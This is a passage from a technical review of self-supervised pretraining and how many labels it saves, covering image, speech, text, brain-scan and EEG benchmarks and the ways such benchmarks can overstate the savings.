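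A low contrastive loss is little evidence that an encoder has learned useful features. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a unique watermark to each CIFAR-10 image, and SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero, as with the identifying pixels that Saunshi and colleagues added.

### Reconstruction follows the variance of the pixels

An encoder trained to rebuild its input with limited room keeps the factors that most reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose it can store one number per photograph, and that overall brightness accounts for 90 units of the variation in pixel values and the shape of an animal's ears for 1. Storing brightness reduces the squared error by 90 and storing ear shape by 1, so the encoder keeps brightness and discards ear shape, as in principal component analysis.

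Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions of high variance in images are the ones useful for classification. They filtered every image in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, then trained a classifier with labels. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the total variance, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which held 20% and overlapped slightly with the first set. The directions needed for reconstruction and classification differed more for images with backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes, and largely coincided for simple images without backgrounds.

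A large enough autoencoder can eventually keep both kinds of information, but it learns the low-variance directions much more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun suggest this is one reason masked autoencoders keep improving on ImageNet even after 1,600 passes through the data. Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of what the features contain. By adding a classification signal during training, they produced autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

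Masking can reduce the mismatch between reconstruction and classification. Balestriero and LeCun cite an ImageNet accuracy of about 50% for masked autoencoders trained without masks and 74% for those trained with them. They prove that in linear networks, another common corruption, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, doesn't affect later supervised performance on any task. In their analysis, masking can help or hurt, depending on the dataset and the size of the hidden patches. It improved the fit between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100 but mostly worsened it on handwritten Arabic digits, where the fit was already good. Someone who doesn't yet know the later task therefore can't tell which mask is best.

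All these tests measure classification, but reconstruction may work better for tasks that depend on exact positions or colours. *PoseBench* (2026), a study of whether encoders register the pose of objects, notes that rebuilding raw pixels forces an encoder to retain fine spatial detail. Contrastive training with crops and recolouring does not reward an encoder for keeping that detail.

Many recent methods combine the two approaches or predict something other than pixels. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), predicting masked pixels typically produces less abstract features than matching two views. I-JEPA, the method that paper extends, predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) offers proofs of the benefits of predicting in feature space. Training for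 DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, combines a loss for whole images with one for individual patches (*Growing to See*, 2026).

Spatial information can survive well in such encoders. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that DINOv2 keeps a two-dimensional map of where each patch lies in the image through all its layers, whereas a supervised model reduces the map to almost a single line by its middle layers. A predictor that has to locate objects could use these patch positions, although they are not the positions of the objects themselves. The choice of layer matters here too. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), which tests whether encoders can recognise rotated objects and text, every model held the information about text in its earlier layers, but only DINOv3 and CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, still had it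 in their final layers.

### The ideal features for one set of invariances

*Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the best possible representation once a designer has decided what to discard. It considers augmentations that sort all possible inputs into *m* groups of interchangeable inputs, and later tasks that give all members of a group the same label. A representation is ideal for linear probes if, for each such task, some probe can solve it perfectly, and if probes trained on few labels perform as well as possible in the worst case.

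They prove that a linear probe can separate *m* groups in any combination exactly when it can identify each group, all members of a group have the same features, and the features span at least *m* − 1 dimensions. For example, with two features, cats, dogs, oranges and lemons could be at the corners of a square. If cats and dogs are at opposite corners, no straight line separates the animals from the fruit, and every other arrangement on the square fails for some other pairing. With three features, the groups can be at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any combination of them from the rest.

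If each of the 480,000 images in Shapes3D formed its own group, a linear probe would need 479,999 features to handle every possible labelling. Far smaller representations can still be useful because almost all of those labellings are arbitrary and nobody would want to predict them.

The number of labels grows in the same way. With ideal features, one labelled example reveals the label of its whole group, so a probe can go wrong only on groups that it has not seen. If the groups are equally common, a given group is missing from *n* random examples with probability

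(1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

and this is also the worst-case error. Reducing it to 10% takes 22 labels with 10 groups, 230 with 100 and 2,302 with 1,000. Stronger augmentations merge groups and so save labels, but each merger also rules out tasks. An encoder that ignores whether an object faces left or right might halve the number of groups, and nobody could then use its features to predict the direction.

Dubois and colleagues do not expect real training to reach this ideal, but their theory led to practical changes, such as using more features and putting a projector on only one of SimCLR's two branches. These changes raised accuracy on TinyImageNet by 5 points, which supports their design advice, although the evidence comes from a single kind of task.

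### Human choices in unlabelled data

Someone has to decide which changes a training method should treat as irrelevant. Mirroring a photograph is harmless for recognising cups but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, uses this example to argue that human judgement enters pretraining even when nobody supplies labels.

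People choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle, and dataset builders choose which pictures to include. Even an unfiltered web search for "tiger" returns mostly centred tigers in standard poses. Contrastive learning works better when the object is centred, because two random crops are then likely to show parts of the same thing. In a street scene, one crop might show a bicycle and the other a shop window, and the loss would still push their features together.

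Lao compares encoders from the DINO family using linear probes on ImageNet. Accuracy rose as training used more object-centred images, but dropped when the extra images were more generic. More unlabelled data can therefore lower accuracy if it fits the objective or the test less well. Because ImageNet is itself object-centred, the drop doesn't show that generic images produce worse features for other tasks.

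DINOv2 was trained without labels, but on a heavily curated dataset. According to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026), the dataset began with a large version of ImageNet and a collection of landmark photographs, and adding similar-looking web images brought the total to 142 million. People had therefore chosen the categories that shaped the collection.

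One objection is that all learning depends on human choices, and that distinguishing labelled from unlabelled data was never meant to remove them. Lao accepts that such choices are unavoidable and often useful, and notes that some helpful assumptions come from geometry or motion instead, but asks researchers to state which assumptions a method relies on. This matters for label savings because label budgets leave out the work of choosing and framing photographs. The same method may save fewer labels in fields where no one has done that work, such as brain recordings.

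### What "general-purpose" can mean

No short list of features can serve every task, so a representation can only be general over some family of tasks. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), on diagnosing a form of leukaemia, accordingly defines suppression relative to target features that a researcher names first. Suppression occurs when the representation fails to capture at least one of them.

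The pretraining data and the objective together determine which tasks a representation suits. Training does not push an encoder to record a factor that never varies in its data, and the objective favours some of the remaining factors over others. SimCLR with its usual augmentations is most reliable for tasks that depend on properties that survive cropping and recolouring and that the encoder does not neglect in favour of easier cues. Recognising the main object in a photograph is one such task, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor test of how well the representation works for other kinds of task.

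Lorenz and colleagues trained linear probes on 24 frozen encoders to tell live faces from printed photographs and replayed videos, a task far from object recognition. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the largest DINOv3 encoder had an average error of 5.7%. MSN, which did well on ImageNet with three labels per class, performed close to chance. It learns by matching heavily masked images to complete ones, which may discard the fine texture that distinguishes a printed face from a live one, but Lorenz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

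## Benchmarks that vary the number of labels in images, speech and text

Researchers have most often measured label savings in recognising the main object in a photograph, a task that suits most self-supervised image encoders. They usually pretrain an encoder on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images without labels, then train a classifier for the 1,000 classes using the labels of 1% of the images (12,811, or about 13 per class) or 10% (128,116).

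### ImageNet with 1% and 10% of the labels

In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) reported a larger reduction in the number of labels needed than any earlier learned features had given. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) cuts an image into overlapping patches and trains a network to predict the features of one patch from those of its neighbours. The network must pick the true features from a set that also contains features of other patches and other images. Hénaff and colleagues then trained a classifier on the CPC features, fine-tuned the whole model, and compared it with the best network they could train from raw pixels.

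| Share of ImageNet labels | Accuracy from raw pixels (%) | Accuracy with CPC pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.1 | 52.7 |
| 2% | 34.8 | 60.4 |
| 5% | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| 100% | 80.2 | 83.4 |

With 1% of the labels, the CPC model beat the pixel model trained on 5%, and with half the labels it beat the pixel model trained on all of them. It therefore needed two to five times fewer labels. The CPC model had over 500 million parameters and the pixel model about 60 million, but size alone does not explain the lead, because the larger architecture reached only 80.3% when trained from scratch on all the labels.

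Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, found that larger encoders need fewer labels. The largest version of their contrastive method, SimCLRv2, has 795 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it reached 74.9% accuracy with 1% of the labels, or about 13 images per class, and 80.1% with 10%. A standard ResNet-50 trained with the same method, with 24 million parameters, reached 57.9% and 68.4%. The larger network therefore led by 17 points with 1% of the labels, compared with 4 points when both architectures learned from scratch with all the labels. It did better even though a larger network might be expected to overfit so few images more easily. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it learns a wider range of features, which makes it more likely to have the ones a task needs.

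They then reused the unlabelled images for distillation, in which a new network learned to reproduce the class probabilities that the fine-tuned network assigned to every training image. Distillation raised the best results to 76.6% and 80.9%. It brought a ResNet-50 to 77.5% with 10% of the labels, slightly above the 76.6% of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with all of them.

Distillation is specific to the ImageNet classes, so the extra gain is not evidence for general-purpose features. Other task-specific methods also performed well. FixMatch trains a classifier to give a heavily altered image the label that it confidently gave a lightly altered version. With a ResNet-50 and 10% of the labels, FixMatch reached 71.5% and MPL, another such method, reached 73.8%, compared with 68.4% for SimCLRv2 before distillation. With a network of that size and that many labels, someone who cared only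 about ImageNet would have done better without a general-purpose encoder.

Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*, reached 75.7% with 1% of the labels using a linear probe on frozen features. Their encoder, MSN, had only 86 million parameters. For a larger MSN encoder, they reported enough results to draw a full label curve:

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 5 | about 13 | about 1,280 |
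|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 57.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 80.7 |

The last step multiplies the number of labels by a hundred and adds less than 6 points, as one would expect if most of the remaining error came from the frozen features.

MSN's success with few labels could not have been predicted from its results with many. When fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, MSN and the masked autoencoder MAE were almost equally accurate on the same architecture, at 83.4% and 83.6%. With one labelled image per class, MSN reached 49.8% and MAE 8.2%. MSN's accuracy also depended on how the images were augmented. When it had to match a masked image to an unmasked copy with the same colours, it relied on colour statistics, and its accuracy with 1% of the labels was 7%. Recolouring the images raised this to 49%.

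Scores on the 1% test have not risen much since. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* reports 70.8% for its own method after fine-tuning and 73.3% for a larger I-JEPA encoder. Neither method uses the hand-designed image changes that SimCLRv2 and MSN rely on, so both achieve similar results with fewer human assumptions.

### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

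Developers of the leading encoders have moved from ImageNet to much larger collections of web images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, mainly on 1.7 billion images selected from a pool of 17 billion. A linear probe trained on its frozen features with all the ImageNet labels reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for DINOv2. The best encoder trained on captioned images, PEcore, reached 89.3%.

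*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller DINOv3 encoder with few labels on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, pet breeds, aircraft models, textures and satellite images. The table compares its results with published ones for the caption-trained CLIP, whose vision network is similar in size. Both rows are averages for linear probes trained only on labelled images.

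| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (%) | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| CLIP (%) | 45.8 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 78.8 |

DINOv3 needed four labelled images per class to match what CLIP achieved with 16. The factor of four is approximate because the probes may have been tuned differently, but it shows that better features continued to reduce the number of labels needed well after 2022.

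Some of the newest encoders combine several kinds of pretraining. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to imitate DINOv3, SigLIP2 (which was trained with captions) and SAM3 (which outlines objects). Such an encoder may be the best choice for someone with few labels, but its results can't show what unlabelled images provide on their own.

### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

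For speech recognition, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, pretrained an encoder on 53,000 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. The method hides stretches of the audio and trains the network to pick the correct sound unit for each hidden moment from a set of alternatives. They then fine-tuned the encoder to output letters, using between ten minutes and 960 hours of transcribed speech. The table gives the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) on clear recordings.

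| Transcribed speech | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (%) | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Ten minutes is 48 short recordings. These results also depend on a language model trained on the text of thousands of books, which helps choose the most plausible sequence of words. Without it, the error rate after ten minutes of transcripts was about 40%, because the encoder had learned to distinguish sounds but could not learn English spelling from 48 recordings. The book text needed no labels, so the method still needs fewer transcripts, but this would be hard to repeat in a language with little written text.

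Later work reduced the need for transcripts further. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trained an encoder to predict which cluster of sounds each hidden moment belonged to, and reached an error rate of 4.6% with the same ten minutes of transcribed speech. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used no transcribed speech. It trained one network to turn wav2vec 2.0 features into sequences of speech sounds that a second network could not distinguish from those of real text. Its error rate on the harder LibriSpeech recordings was 5.9%, compared with 8.2% for wav2vec 2.0 with ten minutes of transcripts.

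In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach, training their model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web. Users need no labels of their own for the languages Whisper handles well. Self-supervised pretraining remains most useful for languages with few such transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), from Meta, extends the wav2vec 2.0 approach to more than 1,600 languages. One version can attempt a new language without further training, given a few recordings and their transcripts in its input.

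### From fine-tuning to prompts in text

In 2018, language models greatly reduced the number of labels needed for text classification. Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. ULMFiT trains a network in three stages. The network first learns to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, then does the same with texts from the task, and finally learns from labelled examples to classify those texts.

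On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When the second stage also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the factor rose to 100. On news articles, the factor was 20 without extra unlabelled text and 50 with it. The well-known hundredfold saving therefore depends on having a large collection of unlabelled texts from the same source as the texts to be classified.

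Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model a new task without training it further, so its weights didn't change. They put the labelled examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. To classify a film review, for instance, a user writes out several reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with the new review. The model's next word is the prediction. With 32 examples per task, their model GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. BERT, fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

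A prompt can also describe the task in words, which a probe cannot use. A probe trained on four reviews has to infer from them that the task concerns sentiment and not, say, length. But a prompt has room for only a limited number of examples, and early models did not always make good use of extra ones. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing*, found that linear probes on a language model's features gained more from additional labels than prompts did. They combined the advantages of both by adding a prompt to each input before computing its features.

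Fine-tuning can outperform in-context learning even with few labels. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) trained a small set of weights added to an 11-billion-parameter model, which then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on held-out tasks. But the smaller model had already learned from many other labelled tasks, so its advantage did not come from unlabelled text alone.

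Longer prompts have since made prompting more competitive with fine-tuning. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts containing hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. Accuracy kept rising on many tasks, especially those with many classes, and often approached or exceeded that of fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning needed more data but could overtake prompting when it had enough. Prompting is therefore a sensible first choice with a handful of examples, but a trained predictor becomes more attractive as labels accumulate or when there are so many inputs to process that long prompts become expensive.

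Bensaid and colleagues calculated how many labelled examples a verbal description replaces in image classification. Caption-trained models such as CLIP place images and words in the same feature space, so the class name "tabby cat" gives a first estimate of where pictures of tabby cats lie. Suppose that the images of a class scatter around its centre with variance σ², and that the name misses the centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from *n* labelled images with average features *x̄* and a name with features *t* is

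(*n x̄* + κ*t*)/(*n* + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

so the name counts as κ additional images. With κ = 4, it provides 80% of the estimate when there is one labelled image and 20% when there are 16. For seven caption-trained models, the best value of κ was 4 or 8. It was 1 for a version of DINOv2 whose developers had added a text component later, using far fewer captions.

Given the class names, the caption-trained encoder PE-Core-L reached 83.8% on the 11 datasets with no labelled images and 87.1% with one per class. DINOv3, without the names, reached 62.0% with one labelled image per class. Part of this gap comes from PE-Core-L's larger vision network. Still, most users know the names of their classes, so comparisons that leave names out overstate how many labelled images those users need.

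### Self-supervised or supervised pretraining

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2021) compared 13 self-supervised encoders with one trained on ImageNet labels. The 40 test tasks included classification with few and many labels, and detecting and outlining objects. On most tasks, the best self-supervised encoder beat the supervised one, but no single method was best on every task. This comparison favours self-supervised learning because it picks the best of 13 encoders separately for each task, which a user who has to choose one in advance can't do. An encoder's ImageNet accuracy predicted its performance well on other classification tasks with many labels, less well on those with few labels, and worst on tasks such as detection.

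In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders on several large image collections, including photographs of thousands of plant and animal species. SimCLR came close to supervised learning on broad classes but fell far behind on narrow ones, such as individual species. One explanation they suggest is that the usual augmentations remove details, such as colour, that distinguish similar species. Increasing the number of pretraining images beyond about 500,000 helped only modestly, and adding images from another domain did not make the features more general.

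Larger encoders and better-chosen images have since improved the fine-grained features learned without labels. On iNaturalist 2021, which covers 10,000 species, a linear probe on DINOv3 reached 89.8%, compared with 87.0% for PEcore. On the 2018 version, PEcore led by 86.6% to 85.6%. These probes used all the labels, and PEcore learned from captions, so the results do not repeat the earlier comparison with species labels. They do show that an encoder trained without labels can learn excellent fine-grained features.

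The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to label every pixel in images of outdoor scenes. A DINOv3 encoder with 840 million parameters scored 74.68%, compared with 66.05% for a supervised encoder with 3 billion. The two had different architectures, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. In satellite imaging, however, *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that, with 10% of the labels, a fine-tuned supervised ImageNet encoder matched or beat several specialised self-supervised ones.

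### How benchmarks can overstate the savings

In the 1% ImageNet test, the other 99% of the training images can still be used for pretraining, and CPC, SimCLRv2 and MSN all used them. This is fair because pretraining used neither the labels nor the test images. But someone who can label only 13 pictures of each class rarely has another 1,270 unlabelled pictures of each, in a collection with no irrelevant images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet is well curated and may not represent real applications.

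In the ULMFiT experiments, access to unlabelled reviews from the test's own source raised the saving in labels from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (Hsu, Sriram and colleagues, 2021) examined speech recognisers trained on transcripts from a different kind of recording than the test. Adding unlabelled recordings of the test's kind to pretraining closed 66% to 73% of the gap to recognisers trained on transcripts of the right kind. A benchmark that always supplies matched unlabelled data therefore gives a poor estimate of what users without such data can expect.

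Modern encoders may have an advantage on familiar benchmarks even when they learn from the whole web. Siméoni and colleagues assembled part of DINOv3's pretraining data by searching for web images similar to those in chosen datasets. They also added ImageNet itself, which supplied 10% of the training batches. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses the same proportion of ImageNet batches and reports nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet.

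Siméoni and colleagues trained the same encoder on different image collections to measure the effect of image selection. In the table, "clustering" means balancing the web images across visual concepts without reference to any benchmark, and "retrieval" means choosing images that resemble selected datasets.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | iNaturalist 2021 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
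|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Clustering | 79.4 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 72.3 |
| Retrieval | 84.0 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 70.7 |
| Full mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 72.8 |

On ImageNet, retrieval scored 4.6 points higher than clustering in nearest-neighbour accuracy and 1.3 points higher with a linear probe. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 1.6 points lower. Choosing images that resemble particular datasets therefore improves some scores without making the features better in general. These tests used all the labels, so they don't measure how much the selection method matters with one or five labels per class.

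Bensaid and colleagues added a second, self-supervised encoder to the caption-trained SigLIP and used 16 labelled images per class. Adding DINOv3 raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. Adding Web-SSL, whose developers had not selected images to resemble benchmarks, raised it by 1.9 points. This is some evidence that more than half of the gain does not depend on benchmark-like pretraining images, although the two added encoders also differ in size and training.

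Reported label counts can also leave out the labels used for tuning. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 labelled images, so a team that trains on 1% of the training labels and tunes on the whole validation set has used 62,811 labels, equivalent to nearly 5% of the training set. In *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026), a paper on classifying galaxies, the declared label budget includes every label used to decide when to stop training.

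Tuning inflates results more when it allows more choices. Bensaid and colleagues tuned only two settings and used the same values for all datasets. When they replaced the large validation sets with ones that had only as many images per class as the training sets, no average changed by more than 0.3 points. Prompts can be worded in far more ways. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) selected prompts using only the few labelled examples a user would really have. The selected prompts were barely better than random ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with many additional labels. Some early studies of learning from a few examples had therefore used far more labels than they counted.

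Accuracy also depends on which examples are labelled. Assran and colleagues drew three random sets of labelled ImageNet images, and MSN's accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.7 points. For one MAE encoder with two images per class, the standard deviation was 1.8 points. ImageNet's 1,000 classes help to average out this variation. If the accuracy for each class varied independently by 10 points, the average would vary by 10/√1000 = 0.3 points with 1,000 classes but by 10/√2 = 7 points with two. A single draw can therefore be informative on ImageNet but nearly useless for a small medical or industrial task.

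*Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) tests methods with one, two or four labels per class. It averages results over five or six draws of labelled images and gives every method the same images in each draw, so that a lucky draw cannot favour one method. Results can also vary between pretraining runs. The 2026 method that scored 70.8% with 1% of the ImageNet labels beat an I-JEPA encoder of the same size by 1.4 points, but the comparison used a single run, so the lead may be partly luck.

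## Field tests in medicine, biology and sensing, where labels are scarce

The 1% ImageNet test provides over a million relevant pictures without labels, and its training and test images come from the same source. Hospitals and laboratories seldom have either advantage. Their labelled cases may come from one site and their patients from another. In many fields, specialists have also already designed features that work well.

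### Brain scans from hospitals in another country

The organizers of FOMO25 built this difficulty into the contest. The labelled scans for detecting infarcts and outlining tumours came from India, those for estimating age came from Boston, and all the test scans came from Denmark. Munk and colleagues report results for 19 models from 16 teams. The ten models in the Method Track were pretrained only on the unlabelled scans the organizers supplied, while the nine in the Open Track could use any pretraining data.

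For infarcts, the measure was AUROC, the probability that a scan with an infarct gets a higher score than a scan without one, so guessing gives 0.5. For tumours, it was the Dice score, 2|*A* ∩ *B*|/(|*A*| + |*B*|), where *A* is the predicted region and *B* is the region an expert drew. The Dice score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions don't overlap. For age, the measure was the average error in years.

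| Task | Labelled cases for entrants | From scratch, same cases | From scratch, Danish cases | Best Method Track entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts (AUROC) | 21 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Tumour outlines (Dice) | 23 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Age (error in years) | 200 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

The best contest entries did better than the networks trained on Danish scans, even though those networks were trained and tested on scans from the same country. For infarcts, the networks also had 80 labelled scans, almost four times as many as the contest entries had.

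The last column overstates what a user could expect, because it takes the best of ten entries for each task, and a different team won each one. The winner on infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 on tumours and an age error of 17.6 years, which is worse than training from scratch. The overall winner, FOMO2JOMO, came first on age and second on infarcts, but its Dice score on tumours was only 0.095. Of the 19 models, 16 ranked above the networks trained from scratch on the same cases. Only FOMO2JOMO's Method Track model was significantly better overall than the networks trained on Danish scans.

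Even the best scores were modest. A Dice score of 0.26 means that a predicted tumour and a real one of the same volume share about a quarter of that volume. The most accurate age estimates were off by an average of 6.8 years. They came from an Open Track entry that Munk and colleagues cite as an example of how well supervised training does when labels are plentiful.

No pretraining objective was best for every task. Models pretrained by masked reconstruction tended to rank higher on tumour outlines than on infarcts, while models that combined reconstruction with a contrastive or similar loss tended to rank higher on infarcts. This is plausible because outlining a tumour depends on local detail. But the contest had only one task of each type, and each team chose its own fine-tuning method, so other differences between the teams could explain the pattern. Teams could also submit unlimited trial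 versions and see their scores on Danish validation scans. They submitted 322, so the entries benefited from some feedback from the target hospitals even though no model was trained on those scans.

Larger encoders had at most a slight advantage in FOMO25, and longer pretraining brought no reliable gain. This is weak evidence against scale, because the models differed in many other ways. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied scale while keeping the method fixed. Their encoder, Neuro-JEPA, learned from up to 1.55 million brain scans by predicting the features of hidden regions. A larger version raised the average AUROC on public datasets by 1.9%, and more pretraining data also helped a little. Three changes to the method helped more, together adding about 6%. One of them reduced the weight of the background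 in the loss, because 40% to 60% of each scan is empty background.

### Strong networks that need no pretraining

Pretraining looks most useful when the alternative is weak. For outlining organs and tumours in 3D scans, the usual alternative is nnU-Net, which adapts its network structure to each dataset and then trains from scratch. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a convolutional and a transformer encoder on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes, then compared them with nnU-Net and earlier pretrained models on 34 datasets for outlining structures. The convolutional encoder beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 Dice points (hundredths of the Dice score). None of the earlier pretrained models beat nnU-Net, although several had looked competitive on narrower benchmarks.

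With only 10 labelled cases, the average gain over training from scratch was 3 points across six datasets. The corresponding gain in FOMO25 was 17 points, perhaps because the change of country, as well as the shortage of labels, hurt the network trained from scratch.

One dataset of pancreas scans shows how much a good design can help without pretraining. The scans have much coarser resolution between slices than within them, so they are poorly suited to a fixed network.

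| Network | From scratch (Dice points) | Pretrained (Dice points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Structure adapted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 |

The network with an adapted structure, trained from scratch, beat the pretrained network with a fixed structure. Harsy and colleagues therefore developed a way to fit pretrained weights to an adapted structure, which gave the best result in the table.

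In whole-scan classification, pretraining raised the transformer's AUROC by 8.3 points, but the pretrained convolutional encoder did worse than the same network trained from scratch. Both used masked reconstruction, so an objective's effect can also depend on the architecture.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check with a simple convolutional network designed for brain scans and trained from scratch on each task. Over 41 combinations of task and scan type, Neuro-JEPA's AUROC was 3.7% higher on average, while the three earlier pretrained models did not consistently beat the simple network. Their few-label tests, which used 16 to 256 positive examples, compared Neuro-JEPA only with those earlier models. On one Alzheimer's dataset it led them by about 15%, although all the models performed similarly with the full set of labels. This is good evidence for choosing Neuro-JEPA over the other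 pretrained models when labels are scarce, but the tests did not measure how many labels pretraining saves compared with training from scratch.

### What pretraining adds for EEG

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested 23 published EEG encoders on 34 datasets and measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy corrected for chance. On average, the encoders scored 0.070 higher than untrained copies, a gain that hand-made features reduced to 0.002. The gain over untrained copies varied widely by task. It was 0.162 for identifying stages of sleep, 0.105 for clinical tasks such as detecting abnormal recordings, 0.055 for detecting which flickering light a person was watching, and 0.029 for motor imagery. For event-related potentials, the brief responses that follow an event such as a flash or a sound, it was −0.002. Only the gains for sleep and clinical tasks were clearly distinguishable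 from zero.

A remaining gain near zero can mean that the hand-made features already capture the information needed for the task, or that both kinds of features miss it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on the same recordings, using labels. The table gives results for one dataset of each type, averaged over the encoders.

| Task | Untrained encoder | Pretrained encoder | Hand-made and untrained | Hand-made and pretrained | Network from scratch |
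|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.537 |
| Abnormal recordings | 0.298 | 0.437 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.532 |
| Flickering lights | 0.271 | 0.377 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.894 |
| Motor imagery | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.440 |
| Event-related potentials | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.341 |

For sleep stages and abnormal recordings, the hand-made features already outperformed the small network, so the pretrained features added little. For the other three tasks, the network extracted much information that neither kind of feature supplied. Some encoders were exceptions. REVE, for instance, still gave an average gain of 0.066 on event-related potentials when used alongside the hand-made features.

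### Pretraining on scrambled recordings

To find out what the encoders had learned, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained new ones on recordings from which they had removed almost everything except the spectra. Any short recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies. For electrode *a*, the wave at frequency *f* can be written as a complex number *X*ₐ(*f*), whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its timing. The researchers turned each angle by a random amount θ(*f*), the same for every electrode:

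*X*ₐ(*f*) → *X*ₐ(*f*) · e^(iθ(*f*))

The strength |*X*ₐ(*f*)|² does not change, and neither does the relation between two electrodes *a* and *b*, *X*ₐ(*f*) · *X*_b(*f*)\* (where the asterisk reverses the sign of the angle), because e^(iθ) · e^(−iθ) = 1. But waves of different frequencies no longer line up as they did. A sharp response shortly after a flash exists only because many waves peak together at that moment, so it can no longer be distinguished from the rest of the recording.

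An encoder pretrained to fill in hidden parts of these scrambled recordings averaged 0.349 across six real EEG datasets. The same encoder scored 0.347 when pretrained on real recordings and 0.146 with no pretraining. Pretraining on data that kept each electrode's spectrum but not the relations between electrodes gave 0.283, and keeping only each electrode's mean and variance gave 0.154. Real and scrambled pretraining also gave nearly the same results with other architectures and with a contrastive objective.

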